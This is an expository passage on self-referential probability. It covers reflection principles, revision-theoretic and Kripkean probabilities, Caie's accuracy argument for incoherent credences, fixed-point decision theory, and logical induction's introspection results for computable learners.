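On the assumption that its credence in rain is 0.7, for example, its credence in rain should be 0.7. The rule is the same-time case of a principle about later credences that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, and he thought this case uncontroversial. As an axiom, however, it contradicts RKf:

1. ¬δ ↔ Pr(δ) = 1 (diagonal lemma)
2. Suppose that Pr(Pr(δ) = 1) > 0. Then the rule, with a = 1, gives Pr(δ | Pr(δ) = 1) = 1.
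3. But by line 1, δ is false if Pr(δ) = 1. By necessitation "δ and Pr(δ) = 1" has probability 0, so Pr(δ | Pr(δ) = 1) = 0. This contradicts line 2.
4. So Pr(Pr(δ) = 1) = 0.
5. By line 1, ¬δ has the same probability as "Pr(δ) = 1". So Pr(¬δ) = 0, and Pr(δ) = 1.
6. Pr(Pr(δ) = 1) = 1 (necessitation, applied to 5)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

An agent could satisfy the first five lines by being certain of δ while giving zero credence to its being certain of δ. Line 6 again depends on the agent being certain of the rule. Van Fraassen's principle for later credences has the same problem. An agent that holds it as an axiom cannot be certain that its credences will stay the same.

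With a range of credences in place of an exact one, the rule is impossible to satisfy even for an agent that has never considered it. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, proves this for two requirements:

- Given that its credence in φ is at least ½, the agent's credence in φ is at least ½.
- Given that its credence in φ is below ½, the agent's credence in φ is below ½.

Let π be equivalent to "my credence in π is below ½". If the agent gives π positive credence, then its credence in π, given that this credence is below ½, is its credence in π given π, which is 1, violating the second requirement. If the agent gives π credence 0, then its credence in π, given that this credence is at least ½, is its credence in π given ¬π, which is 0, violating the first. The proof uses only coherence. It also works if the credences mentioned in π belong to someone else, so an agent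 cannot defer to an expert in this way about a sentence of the form "the expert's credence in this sentence is below ½".

Campbell-Moore thinks the fault lies in the usual formulation of introspection, not in introspection itself, and she adds a truth predicate. In her version, if it is *true* that Pr(φ) ≥ r, then Pr(Pr(φ) ≥ r) = 1. This can hold in a revision sequence, where a sentence counts as true, or as certain, at one stage if it held at the stage before. "It is true that Pr(φ) ≥ r" and "it is certain that Pr(φ) ≥ r" then both depend on the same earlier credence. Without the word "true", the condition concerns the present credence and the conclusion concerns the earlier one, and these differ for sentences such as δ. A similar change makes the rule about conditional credences consistent. The repaired principles keep much of the original idea, but an agent can apply them only to credences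 it counts as truly described, which may not include its present credence in δ.

### Probability as how often a sentence holds

Revision sequences also suggest a different notion of probability. The revision theory of truth puts the liar λ in the same class as every other sentence whose truth value never settles, but we can distinguish among these sentences by counting how often each one holds.

If the first guess S₀ is empty, the liar holds at stages 0, 2, 4 and so on. The proportion of stages at which it has held so far is 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, …, which approaches ½. A sentence equivalent to "either this sentence is not true, or it is not true that it is true" holds at stages 0 and 1, fails at stage 2, and repeats this pattern, so its probability is ⅔.

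Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, used such proportions to satisfy a weakened T-schema. It requires φ and Tφ to have equal probability for every φ, though they need not be equivalent. This already determines the liar's probability. Since λ is equivalent to ¬Tλ,

Pr(λ) = Pr(¬Tλ) = 1 − Pr(Tλ) = 1 − Pr(λ),

so Pr(λ) = ½.

The proportions meet the requirement because, after the first stage, Tφ holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before. Over the first n stages, the number of stages where φ holds differs by at most 1 from the number where Tφ holds, so the proportions differ by at most 1/n. If the proportions converge, they have the same limit.

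Some proportions have no limit. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, describe a sentence that changes its status only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each unbroken run is twice as long as everything before it, so the proportion keeps rising to at least ⅔ and falling to at most ⅓. Leitgeb therefore used a Banach limit, which assigns a number even to sequences without an ordinary limit. Shifting a sequence by one step doesn't change its Banach limit, so φ and Tφ always have equal probability. However, there are many Banach limits, and they can give sentences like this one different probabilities.

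These probabilities are only finitely additive. Suppose S₀ is empty. Then 0 = 0 with k T's in front is true from stage k on, so the sentence "0 = 0 holds with k T's in front but not with k + 1" is true only at stage k and has probability 0. But at every finite stage, this sentence is true for some k, so the claim that there is such a k has probability 1, whereas countable additivity would require it to have probability 0.

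The finite stages also give some sentences the wrong probability. The claim that "0 = 0" stays true however many T's are put in front of it is false at every finite stage, so it gets probability 0 when it should get 1. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore extend the count to infinite stages, where proportions have no obvious meaning. They take finite samples of stages, calculate the proportion of stages in each sample where a sentence is true, and fix a rule, called an ultrafilter, for which collections of samples count as "enough". The sentence has probability r if, for any margin of error, enough samples have a proportion within that margin of r.

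For φ and Tφ to have equal probability, the rule must count samples made up of long unbroken runs of stages as enough. In a run of k stages, the proportions for φ and Tφ differ by at most 1/k, as before. The liar then has probability ½ again. The paper also favours leaving out the early stages, because they give the wrong status to some unproblematic sentences.

A second version allows infinitesimal probabilities. It restores a strong form of infinite additivity, but the probabilities of φ and Tφ may then differ by an infinitesimal amount.

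Campbell-Moore and colleagues call these numbers semantic probabilities and do not identify them with an agent's credences. They describe how a paradoxical sentence behaves, not how strongly anyone should expect a coin to land heads. The two may be connected, since an agent that knew the semantic probabilities would arguably have to adopt them as its credences in such sentences.

In later work that Campbell-Moore develops, Leitgeb also put the proportions into the language. At each stage, Pr(φ) is the proportion of earlier stages at which φ held. The sentence α from Christiano's system is equivalent to Pr(α) < 0.3. When its proportion is below 0.3, α holds and the proportion rises; otherwise α fails and the proportion falls. The proportion therefore approaches 0.3, the value Christiano's principle requires. The proportion for δ approaches 1, which also agrees with the principle. But Leitgeb's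 axioms for this combined language include those of FS, so they are ω-inconsistent too.

RKf and RKσ are both consistent, but only RKf is ω-consistent. Both are compositional for "not" but not for "and" or "or", and both replace naive reflection with necessitation. Leitgeb's revision probabilities instead replace naive reflection with the requirement that φ and "φ is true" have equal probability, but they are not countably additive.

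## Claims whose truth depends on how strongly they are believed

Everyday situations can also produce sentences about an agent's own credences, without the diagonal lemma. In an example Campbell-Moore adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss promotes only people who seem unsure of themselves, and Alice is bad at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below ½. The sentence π, equivalent to "my credence in π is below ½", has the same structure. In 2013 Michael Caie used π to argue that a rational agent may have incoherent credences.

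### Coherence against introspection

If Alice's credences are coherent and she knows exactly what they are, there is no credence she can have in the promotion, for the same reason that no coherent agent satisfies exact reflection. If her credence were 0.3, she would be certain that it is below ½, and so certain that she will get the promotion. If it were 0.7, she would be certain that she won't.

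Andy Egan and Adam Elga proposed in 2005 that someone like Alice should not believe the account of how her boss decides, because a rational agent never takes its own opinions as a guide to what is false. The same response does not work for π, because arithmetic proves that π is equivalent to the claim about its credence, and a coherent agent is certain of whatever arithmetic proves.

Christiano's agent stays coherent by knowing its credences only approximately, and gives π credence ½. Caie instead considers an incoherent agent with credence ½ in π and credence 1 in ¬π. Since ¬π means "my credence in π is at least ½", this agent is certain of something true about itself, but its credences in π and ¬π add up to 1½ instead of 1.

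### Caie's argument from accuracy

James Joyce's standard defence of coherence, published in 1998, assumes that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one). For any incoherent credences, some other credences have a lower score however the world turns out.

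Caie objects that "however the world turns out" includes situations that could not arise if the agent had the credences in question. If an agent has credence 0.8 in π, the score it would get if π were true is irrelevant, because at that credence π is false. Caie therefore scores credences only in the situation that would result from having them.

| Credence in π | Credence in ¬π | π is | Brier score |
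|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | true | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | false | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.125 |

The last row has the lowest score possible. The best coherent credences, ½ and ½, score twice as badly.

### Caie's argument from betting

The other standard defence of coherence is that an agent with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. With π, even a coherent agent can face a guaranteed loss. An agent with credence 0.6 in π considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if π is true, but π is false at that credence, so the ticket is worthless. An agent with credence 0.3 would sell the ticket for 30p and then owe £1, because π is true at that credence.

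Caie suggests that an agent that cannot avoid a sure loss should make it as small as possible. The smallest loss on a ticket for π is 50p, at credence ½. A ticket for ¬π is then certain to pay £1, so an agent with credence 1 in ¬π pays £1 for it and loses nothing. The recommended credences are again ½ in π and 1 in ¬π.

This result depends on considering each ticket separately. A bookmaker could sell Caie's agent both tickets for £1.50, and since exactly one pays £1, the agent would lose 50p. An agent with coherent credences would pay £1 for the pair and break even. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences in π and ¬π minimise both the loss on each single ticket and the loss on the pair. She makes the proposal precise by minimising the average loss on single £1 tickets, which is the same as following Caie's accuracy rule with plain differences instead of squared ones.

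### Campbell-Moore's reply

In a 2015 reply, which her thesis expands, Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's accuracy rule has consequences he would not want. Replacing "below ½" with "at most ½" makes the sentence true when the agent's credence in it is exactly ½. Judged on this sentence alone, the best credence is then ½, because a lower credence is further from the truth, and a higher one makes the sentence false and is off by more than ½. But the sentence is about the agent's own credence, so the rule requires the agent to be only half sure of a fact about itself. Caie gave up coherence partly because it conflicts with introspection, but his rule conflicts with introspection too.

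The rule can also require different credences in sentences that are obviously equivalent. If the agent is scored on π and "π or 0 = 1", the best credences are ½ in the first and 0 in the second. The rule doesn't explain why credences should lie between 0 and 1 either. For a sentence that is true exactly when its credence is strictly between −¼ and ½, the best credence is −¼. This is a weaker objection, because one can forbid negative credences.

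Another problem is that the recommendation depends on how one measures inaccuracy, whereas in Joyce's argument a wide range of measures lead to coherence. One example is a sentence that is true if either its credence is at most 0.5, or its credence is at most 0.6 and its negation has credence at least 0.2.

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | Average squared difference | Average plain difference |
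|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The second row does better on squared differences and the first row does better on plain differences, and in each case no other credences do better. Since the average plain difference is also the average betting loss, Caie's two arguments can support different credences for the same sentence. They support the same credences for π, but that doesn't indicate a general principle.

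These results make Caie's rule unattractive but do not show what is wrong with it. To explain this, Campbell-Moore uses Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein's distinction between the accuracy of a state of belief and the accuracy that results from adopting it. Caie's rule measures the second. On Konek and Levinstein's view, credences are supposed to fit the world, and an agent gets no credit for making the world fit its credences. An agent should therefore judge other credences by their accuracy in the world as it is now. If its credence in π is ⅓ and it knows this, it knows that π is true, so the most accurate credences are 1 in π and 0 in ¬π.

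This removes the argument for incoherence, but the agent's credences never settle. Once it adopts those credences, π is false, and the opposite credences look best. The agent alternates between the two, as the liar's truth value does under the revision rule for FS, and no credence in π looks best to an agent that holds it.

Campbell-Moore suggests that an agent in this case should not bet at its credences. An agent that knows its credence in π is 0 knows that π is true, so it should pay anything up to £1 for the ticket. This answers Caie's second argument, because the sure loss came from ignoring something the agent knew. But then the agent's credence in π no longer guides its decisions about π, and guiding decisions is much of what a credence is for. Anyone who used the agent's credences to predict its choices, including a later version of the agent, would get this case wrong.

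Another response is to keep coherence and give up introspection. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* supports this by arguing that an agent can be grossly ignorant of its own beliefs without being exposed to a sure loss, provided that it follows a generalised version of the usual rule connecting beliefs with beliefs about beliefs. This weakens the case for treating introspection as a requirement of rationality. It does not help an agent that bets on π at its credence, since that agent loses whether or not it knows its credence.

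### Credences with gaps

If no number is a stable credence for π, an agent might have no exact credence in it. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) allows this by extending Kripke's construction to probability. The construction starts with a set of possible situations and, for each situation, the weights that an agent in it gives to every situation in the set.

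In her example, an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent gives weight ½ to the blue situation and ½ to the red one. Sentences then get their truth values in stages:

1. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue situation and false in the others.
2. "My credence that the ball is blue is ½" becomes true in the blue and red situations.
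3. "I am certain that my credence that the ball is blue is ½" becomes true in the same two situations.

The claim "my credence in φ is at least a" becomes true once the situations where φ is already true have a total weight of at least a. It becomes false once the situations where φ is already false weigh more than 1 − a, because the credence in φ can then no longer reach a. Otherwise it is still undecided. Suppose that three situations weigh ⅓ each, and that φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. The agent's credence in φ is then known only to lie between ⅓ and ⅔, so "at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is undecided.

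As in Kripke's construction, once a sentence has a value, later stages never change it, and the process reaches a fixed point. Ordinary sentences usually end up with a single credence. Now suppose that the agent knows its own weights, meaning that it gives positive weight only to situations in which it has those same weights. The value of π depends only on the agent's weights, so π has the same status in all of these situations. It can't be true in them or false in them, for the same reason that no exact credence worked for Alice. So π has no value, and the agent's credence in it can't be narrowed beyond the range from 0 to 1.

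### Introspection stated with "true"

Campbell-Moore then closes off the fixed point, as in the models of KF, by counting every undecided claim of the form "my credence in φ is at least a" as false. This gives a classical model over the ordinary numbers. In this model, the agent's credence in π is not at least ½, but it is not below ½ either, because "below ½" requires the situations where π is false to have a total weight of more than ½. Since the two phrases now differ in meaning, π has to be read as "my credence in π is not at least ½". So π holds in the closed-off model although the truth predicate does not apply to it, just as KF proves both the liar and that the liar is not true.

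The usual form of introspection would now lead to a contradiction. It requires that if the agent's credence in φ is not at least a, the agent is certain that it is not. So if the agent's credence in π were below ½, the agent would be certain of π, and its credence would be at least ½. Her version uses "true". When the claim that the agent's credence is at least a is *true*, the agent must be certain of that claim, and the same holds for the claim that its credence is not at least a. The requirement applies only to true claims. This version also works in revision sequences.

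The truth predicate applies only to claims that were decided before closing off. For π and ½, neither claim about the credence was decided by then, so the rule does not require the agent to be certain of either. When a claim about the agent's credence is true, the agent's weights alone make it true, and those weights are the same in every situation the agent considers possible. The claim is therefore true in all those situations, and the agent is certain of it.

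Some principles hold even when stated without "true". For example, an agent whose credence in φ is at least a is certain that it is at least a, and an agent whose credence is below a is certain that it is below a. Campbell-Moore still prefers to use the truth predicate, because keeping only the principles that happen to survive without it is not a systematic solution. Her version also fits the view that we should use "true", not a word for belief, for quoting sentences and removing the quotation marks.

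The construction avoids a defect of Christiano's credences. If the weights on situations are countably additive, the lowest and highest credences in "for some x, φ(x)" are the limits, as n grows, of those in "φ(0) or … or φ(n)". But the construction gives up a different part of coherence. The lowest credence in "π or not π" is 0 and the highest credence in "π and not π" is 1, because both sentences lack a truth value.

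A variant in Campbell-Moore's thesis represents the agent by a set of coherent credence functions. A set of two functions is stable for π if one gives π credence 0 and the other gives it credence 1, because each makes the other look best. Both functions give "π or not π" credence 1.

Gaps also make a stable state possible. Campbell-Moore judges the lowest credences by counting undecided sentences as false, and the highest by counting them as true. For suitable measures of inaccuracy, an agent's credence ranges are then the most accurate by its own estimate exactly when they are at a fixed point. An agent that is completely undecided about π therefore has no reason to change its mind, but an agent with any exact credence in π does.

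Even if the agent is stable, the introspection rule doesn't determine whether it should bet on π or how it should treat a plan that succeeds only if π is true. The agent also cannot say within the partial logic that its credence in π is undetermined. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that rationality requires a similar attitude, suspending judgment about such sentences. That seems right for Alice as long as nothing depends on her opinion. If she has to decide whether to sign a lease she can afford only with the promotion, she needs a rule for acting while undecided.

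### Claims that belief makes true

The opposite kind of claim has too many stable credences. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Jennifer Carr, a reliable yoga teacher tells a student that only self-doubt could prevent her from doing a handstand. She will succeed if and only if her credence that she will is at least ½. Certainty of success and certainty of failure would therefore each be perfectly accurate, so Caie's rule favors neither. Kripke's construction has a fixed point for each, and the smallest fixed point does not decide between them.

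If the student wants to do the handstand, there seems to be an obvious reason to prefer the first belief. In 2023 Abram Demski described a decision theory that makes this reason precise. He called it FixDT, for "fixed-point decision theory", a name due to Scott Garrabrant, who also contributed many of the ideas. The agent does not start with credences. It starts with a function b that takes any possible credences p and returns the probabilities that the agent thinks would be correct if it adopted p. The agent then chooses p by two rules:

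- p must confirm itself, so that b(p) = p.
- Among the credences that do, p must have the highest expected utility.

Suppose the student's chance of success depends on her confidence more gradually than in Carr's example. Her chance is 0 if her credence x is at most ¼, 2x − ½ if x is between ¼ and ¾, and 1 if x is at least ¾. Success is worth 10 to her and failure 0.

| Credence in success | Resulting chance | Confirms itself? | Expected utility |
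|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | no | |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | no | |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 10 |

FixDT recommends certainty of success. This is not wishful thinking, because the first rule excludes any credence that would turn out wrong. Caie also judges credences by the world they would produce, but unlike FixDT, he allows an agent to settle on a credence of ½ in π even though π is then certainly false.

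A function that jumps, like the true one for π, may have no fixed point. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and treats this requirement as a limit on how well an agent can know itself. For π, b might fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Its only fixed point is then ½, the same credence as Christiano's agent.

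FixDT could also do without a separate list of actions by treating an action as just an event that depends on the agent's credence in it. Suppose that a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will turn on. The belief that the motor will turn on and the belief that it will stay off are then both self-confirming, and the robot turns on the motor by choosing to believe that it will start.

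### Can an agent learn what its beliefs control?

Demski himself raised the main objection. A robot would have to learn which events depend on its credences, but it can't observe what would have happened at other credences. Suppose the student in the handstand example gives equal weight to the true function and to a false hypothesis that her chance of success is always half her credence. Averaging the two leaves 0 as the only fixed point. At credence 1, the average predicts a chance of only 0.75. So she must be certain of failure, and she fails. Both hypotheses predicted this, so however often she repeats the attempt, she has no reason to move weight from the false one to the true one. Drescher's agent, which never tries option A, is stuck for a similar reason.

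Agents have a better chance of learning fixed points that attract nearby credences. In the table, a credence of 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.7, a credence of 0.7 to a chance of 0.9, and 0.9 to certain success. An agent with a credence near 1 therefore sees results that support the hypotheses moving it towards 1. The fixed point at 0.5 repels nearby credences, because a small error in either direction produces evidence for a larger one. Demski concludes that agents can perhaps learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, one of which may be the best outcome.

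He illustrates this with a news network that forecasts bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, partly because viewers react to the forecasts, so honest reporting pushes the numbers up. The network could publish figures 10% below its honest estimate, but they would no longer be accurate probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

For a robot, a designer could wire the motor so that the good outcomes are attracting points. The wiring would then have to reflect which outcomes are good, and the more it did, the less the robot itself would decide. An agent might instead search for repelling points, since a region whose edges all push outwards must contain one. Demski doubts that this would last, because a hypothesis that supports a repelling point gains no reliable advantage from being right about it. This may be no worse than the ordinary difficulty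 of learning about options one never tries, but it means FixDT needs a separate account of how an agent finds out what it controls.

When a claim's truth depends on how strongly an agent believes it, a successor can also learn less from the agent's record. If the agent always expected to fail and always did, all its forecasts were correct, but the record doesn't show that a different belief would have led to success.

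Campbell-Moore's system is consistent and ω-consistent. It treats truth compositionally, as KF does, but the credences in φ and ψ do not determine the credence in "φ or ψ". It replaces naive reflection with introspection about claims that are true. FixDT, a rule for choosing credences, replaces naive reflection with the requirement that credences confirm themselves, and it leaves ω-consistency open.

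## Logical induction: a learner that predicts its own credences

From the start, Christiano's agent, like any agent with coherent credences about arithmetic, is certain what the 87,653rd digit of π is. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give each possible value a credence of 1/10 and revise this after calculating it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI described a computable learner that works in this way. *Logical Induction* derives the learner's properties from the single condition that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Because the learner is a program, arithmetic can describe its credences, and the learner comes to know them to within margins that shrink over time.

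### Credences as prices

Each day the learner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which is its credence in that sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the learner must buy or sell shares at its own prices. A separate process publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

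A trader is a program that bets against the learner. For day n it writes a formula that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. Two restrictions apply:

- The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The number of shares must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

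The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true. An assignment of truth values counts as possible on day n if it obeys the rules for "not", "and" and "or" and makes every theorem published so far true. A trader *exploits* the learner if its total winnings, calculated each day under every assignment possible that day, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A learner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

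Suppose the learner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. After that, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, and the learner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA cannot prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once a proof of "φ or ψ" appears, these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. So the criterion also restricts the learner's credences in undecidable sentences.

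The logical induction criterion weakens the betting argument for coherence, under which a bookmaker could defeat an agent by knowing one theorem that the agent doesn't. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that an agent fails the weaker condition only if a bookmaker with limited computing power can win arbitrarily large amounts at limited risk.

### Finding the prices

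The algorithm in *Logical Induction* meets the criterion by working out each day's bets before it sets the prices. For a single trader, it works like this:

1. The trader's formula for day n mentions finitely many sentences. A choice of prices for them is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence.
2. Define an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 0 and 1.
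3. The trader's formula is continuous, so the adjustment is too. By Brouwer's theorem, there are prices that it leaves unchanged.
4. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, since any other trade would have moved the price. It therefore cannot gain, whichever sentences are true.
5. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under any assignment. Over all days together, the trader gains at most $1.

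The algorithm combines all efficient traders into a single trader. It includes more of them each day, scales down each one's trades so that its losses cannot exceed a budget, and takes a weighted sum of the results. If any efficient trader could exploit the learner, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit, so no efficient trader can either. The combined trader is computable but not efficient, so the learner needs more computing time than the traders it defeats.

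### Predictions that outrun proof

A learner could also approach certainty in every theorem by pricing each sentence at 0 until its proof appears and at 1 afterwards. A logical inductor learns much sooner. Suppose that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove that it does. For each n, let sₙ be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on input n proves sₙ, but this proof may not appear until long after day n. The price of sₙ on day n still tends to 1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents.

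The same kind of argument applies to unpredictable patterns. If no efficient method can guess the digits of π, the learner's price on day n for "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 0.1. These results apply to sequences of sentences that an efficient program can write down. They do not guarantee a good price for a particular sentence on a particular day, and *Logical Induction* gives only poor bounds on how long the learning takes.

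### Introspection with margins

The learner's own prices form patterns of this kind. If pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, then a sentence such as "pₙ(φ) > 0.7" describes the output of a computation, so PA will eventually prove or refute it. The introspection theorem concerns the price the learner gives such a sentence on day n itself.

Take an efficiently generated sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and bounds aₙ and bₙ, which may depend on the prices. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0, also efficiently generated. Then there are errors εₙ, which also shrink to 0, such that for every n:

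- if pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price on day n of "aₙ < pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, the price on day n of that sentence is below εₙ.

For example, let the bounds be 0.7 and 0.8 and the margin on some late day be 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.75, the learner is nearly certain that the price is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the price is 0.65, the learner is nearly certain that it is not. If the price is 0.795, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the price is within 0.01 of the upper bound.

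The learner's expected value for pₙ(φₙ) on day n also approaches pₙ(φₙ) as n grows. But an expected value can be right even when the beliefs behind it are badly wrong, so the theorem about intervals is more informative.

### "Today's price of this sentence is below 0.8"

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to "pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8", so χₙ is true exactly when the learner's credence in it on day n is below 0.8.

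| Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | true | buy | $0.30 |
| $0.79 | true | buy | $0.21 |
| $0.81 | false | sell | $0.81 |
| $0.90 | false | sell | $0.90 |

Suppose the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until the theorem-publishing process has run the computation and proved χₙ, and collect $1. It could repeat this forever, never risking more than 70 cents at a time. If the price were 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that turn out to be worthless. The same argument works for any other distance from 0.8, so pₙ(χₙ) tends to 0.8.

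A share in χₙ is worth $1 even at a price of 79.999 cents, so a trader that bought one share at every price below 80 cents and sold one at every other price would leave the learner with no safe price. Continuity rules out this trader because its trades jump at 80 cents. An allowed trader might instead buy 20 × (0.8 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means a sale. It buys one share at 75 cents, a fifth of a share at 79 cents, and none at 80 cents. Another trader could react more steeply, but every allowed trader has some price at which it changes from buying to selling, and the algorithm can find a price near the point where their combined trades cancel out.

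The 0.8 is also a forecast of the proportion of the sentences χₙ that are true. At prices very close to 80 cents, a buyer gains about 20 cents if χₙ is true and loses about 80 cents if it is false, so buying every day breaks even if four in five of the sentences are true. If the proportion of true sentences stayed above 0.8 by some fixed amount, a trader could profit by always buying, and if it stayed below by some fixed amount, by always selling. The proportion therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, though it need not converge to it.

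### Why the dates and margins matter

Because χₙ includes a date, coherence and exact self-knowledge clash only on day n. Later prices cannot affect whether χₙ is true, because it concerns only the price on day n. Once that price has been computed, the learner can become certain that χₙ is true or that it is false. By contrast, the undated sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 0.8" would become false as soon as the agent became certain of it.

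On day n itself, the date makes no difference and the margin is needed. The theorem guarantees nothing about prices within δₙ of 0.8, and from some day on the price of χₙ is always in that range, however fast the margins shrink, as long as an efficient program can generate them. The learner can predict that its price is very close to 0.8, but efficient traders cannot predict which side of 0.8 it is on.

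The compromise resembles Christiano's, but the errors here are ordinary positive numbers rather than infinitesimals. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 1" tends to 1 over time, and each day's price is a fraction. This is much like Fallenstein's picture of an agent that calculates successive approximations.

### What the learner knows about its limit

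The price of each sentence converges. Otherwise it would keep moving between two levels, such as 0.4 and 0.6, and a trader could buy at the lower and sell at the higher forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, because traders could profit from any lasting violation, as in the example of "φ or ψ". But the prices on a given day may violate these laws badly.

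| | Prices on day n | Limits of the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | yes | no |
| Coherent | not in general | yes |
| Certain of every theorem | no | yes |

No program can calculate, for every sentence, a day from which the sentence's price stays within ⅓ of its limit, for the same reason that Christiano's credences are uncomputable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* further proves that if coherent credences are certain of PA's theorems, no program can produce estimates that rise towards all the credences from below, or estimates that fall towards all of them from above. The paper concludes that limit-computable credences are useless to finite reasoners, who cannot tell how close any guess is. That is a fair objection to relying on the limit, but it has less force against the daily prices. They become accurate about many patterns long before proofs arrive, although nobody can say in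 advance how long the prices will take to become accurate.

The learner cannot fully know the limits of its own prices either. To see this, let ζ be a sentence equivalent to "for every k ≥ 1, there is a day after day k on which the price of ζ is below 1/k". Because prices converge, this amounts to "the price of ζ tends to 0".

1. Suppose that ζ is true. Then its price tends to 0.
2. But *Logical Induction* proves that a sentence's price tends to 0 only if the learner's theory refutes it. PA refutes no true sentence, so the price of ζ does not tend to 0. This contradicts line 1.
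3. So ζ is false. There is some k such that after day k its price never falls below 1/k, and its limit, x, is above 0.
4. The learner's limiting credence that the price of ζ keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0 is also x, because that claim is equivalent to ζ.

So the learner never becomes certain that its credence in ζ will stay above some positive number, although it will. Its limiting credences therefore violate Christiano's principle, under which, for every number below x, it would be certain that its credence is higher. A logical inductor becomes certain only of what its background theory proves. Sam Eisenstat's limit-computable credences do satisfy the principle, but they assign probability 1 to claims about themselves that their background theory does not prove.

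This limitation is compatible with the introspection theorem. PA can prove or refute a claim about the price on day n because a finite computation settles it, but no finite computation can verify a true claim that a price will never fall below some level.

### Gaifman's condition

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that confidence in all the instances of a generalisation should carry over to the generalisation. His condition sets the credence in "for all x, φ(x)" equal to the limit, as n grows, of the credence in "φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)". For sentences about the natural numbers, this is countable additivity stated with "all" instead of "some".

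The limit of a logical inductor over PA fails this condition, as the consistency of PA again shows. Every finite conjunction of instances of "PA is consistent" is a theorem, so its limiting credence is 1. But PA neither proves nor refutes the generalisation itself, so the generalisation's limiting credence is strictly between 0 and 1.

The learner does acquire a good deal of trust in PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the learner's credence on day n in "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. Similarly, it comes to expect that programs that never stop will still be running after f(n) steps, even if it never becomes certain that they run forever. That is enough for an agent whose plans all have a definite time limit, but not for one that needs a guarantee with no time limit.

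A designer could make the learner certain that PA is consistent by conditioning its credences on that sentence. The result is a logical inductor for PA plus "PA is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, this new theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the new learner also fails Gaifman's condition, this time on the sentence that says the new theory is consistent.

No better algorithm would satisfy the full condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that if coherent credences are certain of PA's theorems and satisfy Gaifman's condition, they give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one:

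1. PA proves or refutes every sentence that a finite calculation can check, so these have the right credence.
2. If "for some x, φ(x)" is true, one of its instances has credence 1, and so does the whole sentence. If it is false, every instance has credence 0. Every finite disjunction of instances then has credence 0 too, and so, by Gaifman's condition, does the whole sentence.
3. A "for all" sentence is the negation of a "for some" sentence, so it has the right credence as well. Repeating the argument one quantifier at a time covers all of arithmetic.

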